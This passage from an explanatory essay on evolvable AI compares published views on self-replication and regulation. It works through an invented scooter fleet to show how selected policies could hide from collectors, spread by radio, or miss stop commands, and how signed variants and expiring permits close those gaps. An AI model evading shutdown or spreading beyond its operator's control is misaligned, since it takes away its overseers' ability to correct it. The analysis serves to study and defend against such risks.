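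The third point seems to go further than the April paper's statement about full self-replication. The word "full" may explain the difference, since a program that copies itself to another computer still relies on people for electricity and hardware. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce this copying ability, but they think the ability could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

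In his response, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that judging systems only by behaviour carries some risk, but adds that breeders judged animals this way for thousands of years without understanding genetics. A company's mistake can spread further than a breeder's, however, because the company may install the same faulty policy on 1,000 scooters, while a misjudged dog usually endangers the people near it. The point about rare failures is therefore strong for fleets, whether or not they evolve. Even 1,000 test trips without an accident cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, a fault that causes an accident on one in every 350 trips.

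Boudry's argument about deception depends on a feedback loop. A moth whose wing pattern deceives birds leaves more offspring, so the pattern spreads, although the moth intends nothing. He argues that a language model in use has no such loop, because deceiving somebody does not produce more copies of it. By this standard, an evolving scooter fleet could produce deception in the biological sense, because a policy that hid scooters from collectors would be copied more often. The company would still control the fleet while this happened.

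They also differ over how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues want regulators to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, because it includes the collapse of society. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more air pollution from fossil fuels. A ban on all adaptation would have drawbacks for vehicles too, since a frozen detector can become less accurate when conditions change.

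A ban on releasing self-replicating AI would be much narrower, and the two sides agree on this point. Müller and colleagues want to require human approval before AI can deploy or host itself, and Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He even thinks it plausible that some will eventually escape, by accident or through malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, whereas Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI could replace or dominate humans.

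### Deciding when a system can evolve

Breeding and uncontrolled evolution are easy to tell apart in extreme cases, but a regulator needs to classify systems in between. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to PNAS, propose checking for five properties:

1. The system can replicate or start new instances by itself.
2. Changes to its software or memory persist and pass to later versions.
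3. It has a way of producing variants, such as rewriting its code or retraining.
4. Something favours some variants over others, such as a reward or market success.
5. It can act on the outside world, for example through cloud services or robots.

Under the letter's proposals, developers of high-impact systems would keep records of which version came from which. They could release a system only if it could not obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, each variant carried a digital signature that the developer could revoke, and the developer had tested that shutdown works. These are mostly yes-or-no rules, and the letter gives no numerical score at which a system becomes too evolvable.

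The scooter fleet has the last four properties, and arguably the first as well, since the server copies policies every night without human approval. An assessor who looked only at what a single scooter can do would find a slow machine with a few adjustable numbers and might not investigate further. Asking the five questions would reveal the evolutionary loop, but the assessor would still need to find out whether the company could stop it.

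### Who controls each part of the scooter fleet

No experiment has tested whether such a fleet could escape control. The answers here are reasoning about an invented case, not a finding.

| Condition | In the invented fleet | What would weaken the company's control |
|---|---|---|
| Who copies the software? | The company's server | Scooters that pass policies directly to one another |
| Who builds the hardware? | Factories, when the company places an order | Automated factories that need no order |
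| What varies? | A few numbers, such as parking distance and passing speed | A policy that can also change how a scooter handles updates and stop commands |
| What do copies inherit? | The policy file | All the software, including the parts that receive updates |
| Who sets the score? | The company | No score, so that whichever policies reach the most scooters spread |
| Who can switch the fleet off? | The company, by remote command or by no longer charging the scooters | Scooters that charge themselves and can ignore the command |

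Hardware may be the strongest barrier to a fleet escaping human control. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, an essay written from a biologist's point of view, argues that computers cannot evolve into humanity's successors unless they learn to replicate without any human help. Boudry and Friederich quote an imaginary example of machines that replicate this way. In "Robotic Park", invented by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, millions of robots fight for control of a factory, and the winners use its 3-D printers to make their offspring.

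A scooter policy has no comparable way to get more scooters. Even if it spread to the whole fleet, it would run on only 1,000 machines. If 5% of them wore out each month and nobody replaced them, about 540 would be left after a year, and flat batteries would stop them long before that. But the company will keep buying scooters as long as they make money, so a profitable policy can end up on more scooters through ordinary business decisions.

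Limited variation is another barrier to escape. Selection can change a parking distance from 10 metres to 7, but no value of that number makes a scooter reject an update. A larger learned policy that controlled routes and parking places would have more ways to interfere with human control, even if the software that receives updates stayed fixed.

### How a hard-to-collect scooter could outlast the others

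A trait can become common even when nothing gets copied. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that differences in survival alone can make a population evolve. A fleet could evolve in the same way if the hire company decided to withdraw it.

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 scooters tend to park where staff have trouble finding them. The company turns off all copying and starts collecting. Each day, staff pick up 30% of the remaining ordinary scooters but only 5% of the remaining hard-to-collect ones:

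| Day | Ordinary scooters left | Hard-to-collect scooters left | Hard-to-collect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980 | 20 | 2% |
| 5 | 165 | 15 | 9% |
| 10 | 28 | 12 | 30% |
| 20 | 1 | 7 | 90% |

Staff removed the easier-to-collect scooters first, so somebody who saw only the last eight might think they were trying to avoid capture. No scooter has changed its behaviour since the first day, and none has any wish to survive. The withdrawal is working, since the number of hard-to-collect scooters falls every day and would drop below one after about two months.

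The outcome is very different if the company only wants to remove the habit and keep the fleet running. Suppose staff return each collected scooter to the street the same day, and the server automatically gives it a policy copied from a randomly chosen scooter that was not collected. The hard-to-collect share rises exactly as in the table, but the fleet stays at 1,000. Collection would therefore raise the number of scooters with the habit to about 300 after ten days and about 900 after twenty.

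The company could end the habit by loading an old, tested policy onto every collected scooter. Nothing in the fleet would prevent this, because the server does all the copying. The habit could survive a determined operator's efforts to remove it only if copying continued without the server.

That could happen if the scooters exchanged policies by radio, as the robots that ran mEDEA exchanged controllers. If each scooter with the habit passed it to one new scooter every five days, and staff took 20 days on average to find and reset each affected scooter, each would pass the habit on about four times before its reset. While the habit was still rare, staff would have to reset affected scooters within five days on average to stop it spreading. Switching off the server would not help. Rana and Singh's signed variants would prevent this kind of spread if every scooter refused any policy the company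 had not signed.

Even then, the company could send a stop command to the whole fleet. Some scooters might miss it even if they had evolved no defence against it. An underground car park, for example, hides a scooter from collectors and may also block its radio signal. Without a signal, the scooter would miss both the stop command and any updates to its policy. If it could also charge itself and exchange policies with nearby scooters, its behaviour could persist after the company had tried to end it.

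A permit that expires would close this gap. Every day, each scooter would need a new permit signed by the company. Without one, it would stop in a safe place and stay there. A fixed component that the learned policy cannot affect would have to enforce the rule. Otherwise, a variant that ignored expired permits would stay in service longer than the rest, and selection would favour it.

These measures work only if the company wants the habit to end. It might leave the habit alone, because parking in alleys lowers its costs. Residents would then be unable to get rid of the scooters outside their homes, although the company could remove them at any time. The city would have to put pressure on the company to act, for example through the terms of its hire licence.
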